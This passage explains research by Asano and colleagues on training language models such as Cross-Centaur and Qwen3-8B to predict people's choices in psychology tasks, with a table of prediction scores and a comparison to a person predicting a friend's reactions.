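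Asano and colleagues sometimes gave the model another participant's record, or none, to check whether it used information about the particular person. They scored the predictions with a logarithmic measure. The table shows these scores converted into the typical probability that Cross-Centaur gave to what the person did.

| Kind of task | With the person's own record | With someone else's record | With no record |
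|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which options pay best | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Weighing risks and delays | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Recognising patterns | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Sharing money | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

The person's own record helped in all four kinds of task, although never by more than about four percentage points. A model that attributed its own choices to everyone would gain nothing from that record. Helen uses the same kind of evidence when she remembers how Marek reacted to earlier setbacks and adjusts her prediction.

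Training a language model on human choices improves some of its predictions but not others. Asano and colleagues built their own version of Centaur by training the small model Qwen3-8B on such choices. It predicted further choices in the same task better than the original Qwen3-8B when the task involved learning which options give the best rewards, but slightly worse when it involved weighing risks and delays or recognising patterns. Binz and colleagues' Centaur might have done better.

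Asking the original Qwen3-8B to reason before predicting lowered the typical probability it gave to people's actual choices from 51 to 36 per cent on the data used to evaluate Centaur. This may be because the model gives too high a probability to the answer it reached by reasoning, and the logarithmic measure heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The additional training also helped less with new kinds of task. When Asano and colleagues left one-off gambles out of that training, Cross-Centaur gave a typical probability of 59 per cent to people's choices between such gambles, compared with 60 per cent for their version of Centaur and 49 per cent for the original Qwen3-8B. Most of the improvement on gambles therefore came from the earlier training on many psychological experiments. Marek's reaction to losing a promotion is less like any of those experiments than one gamble is like another,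 so a model trained on them may predict him much less accurately.
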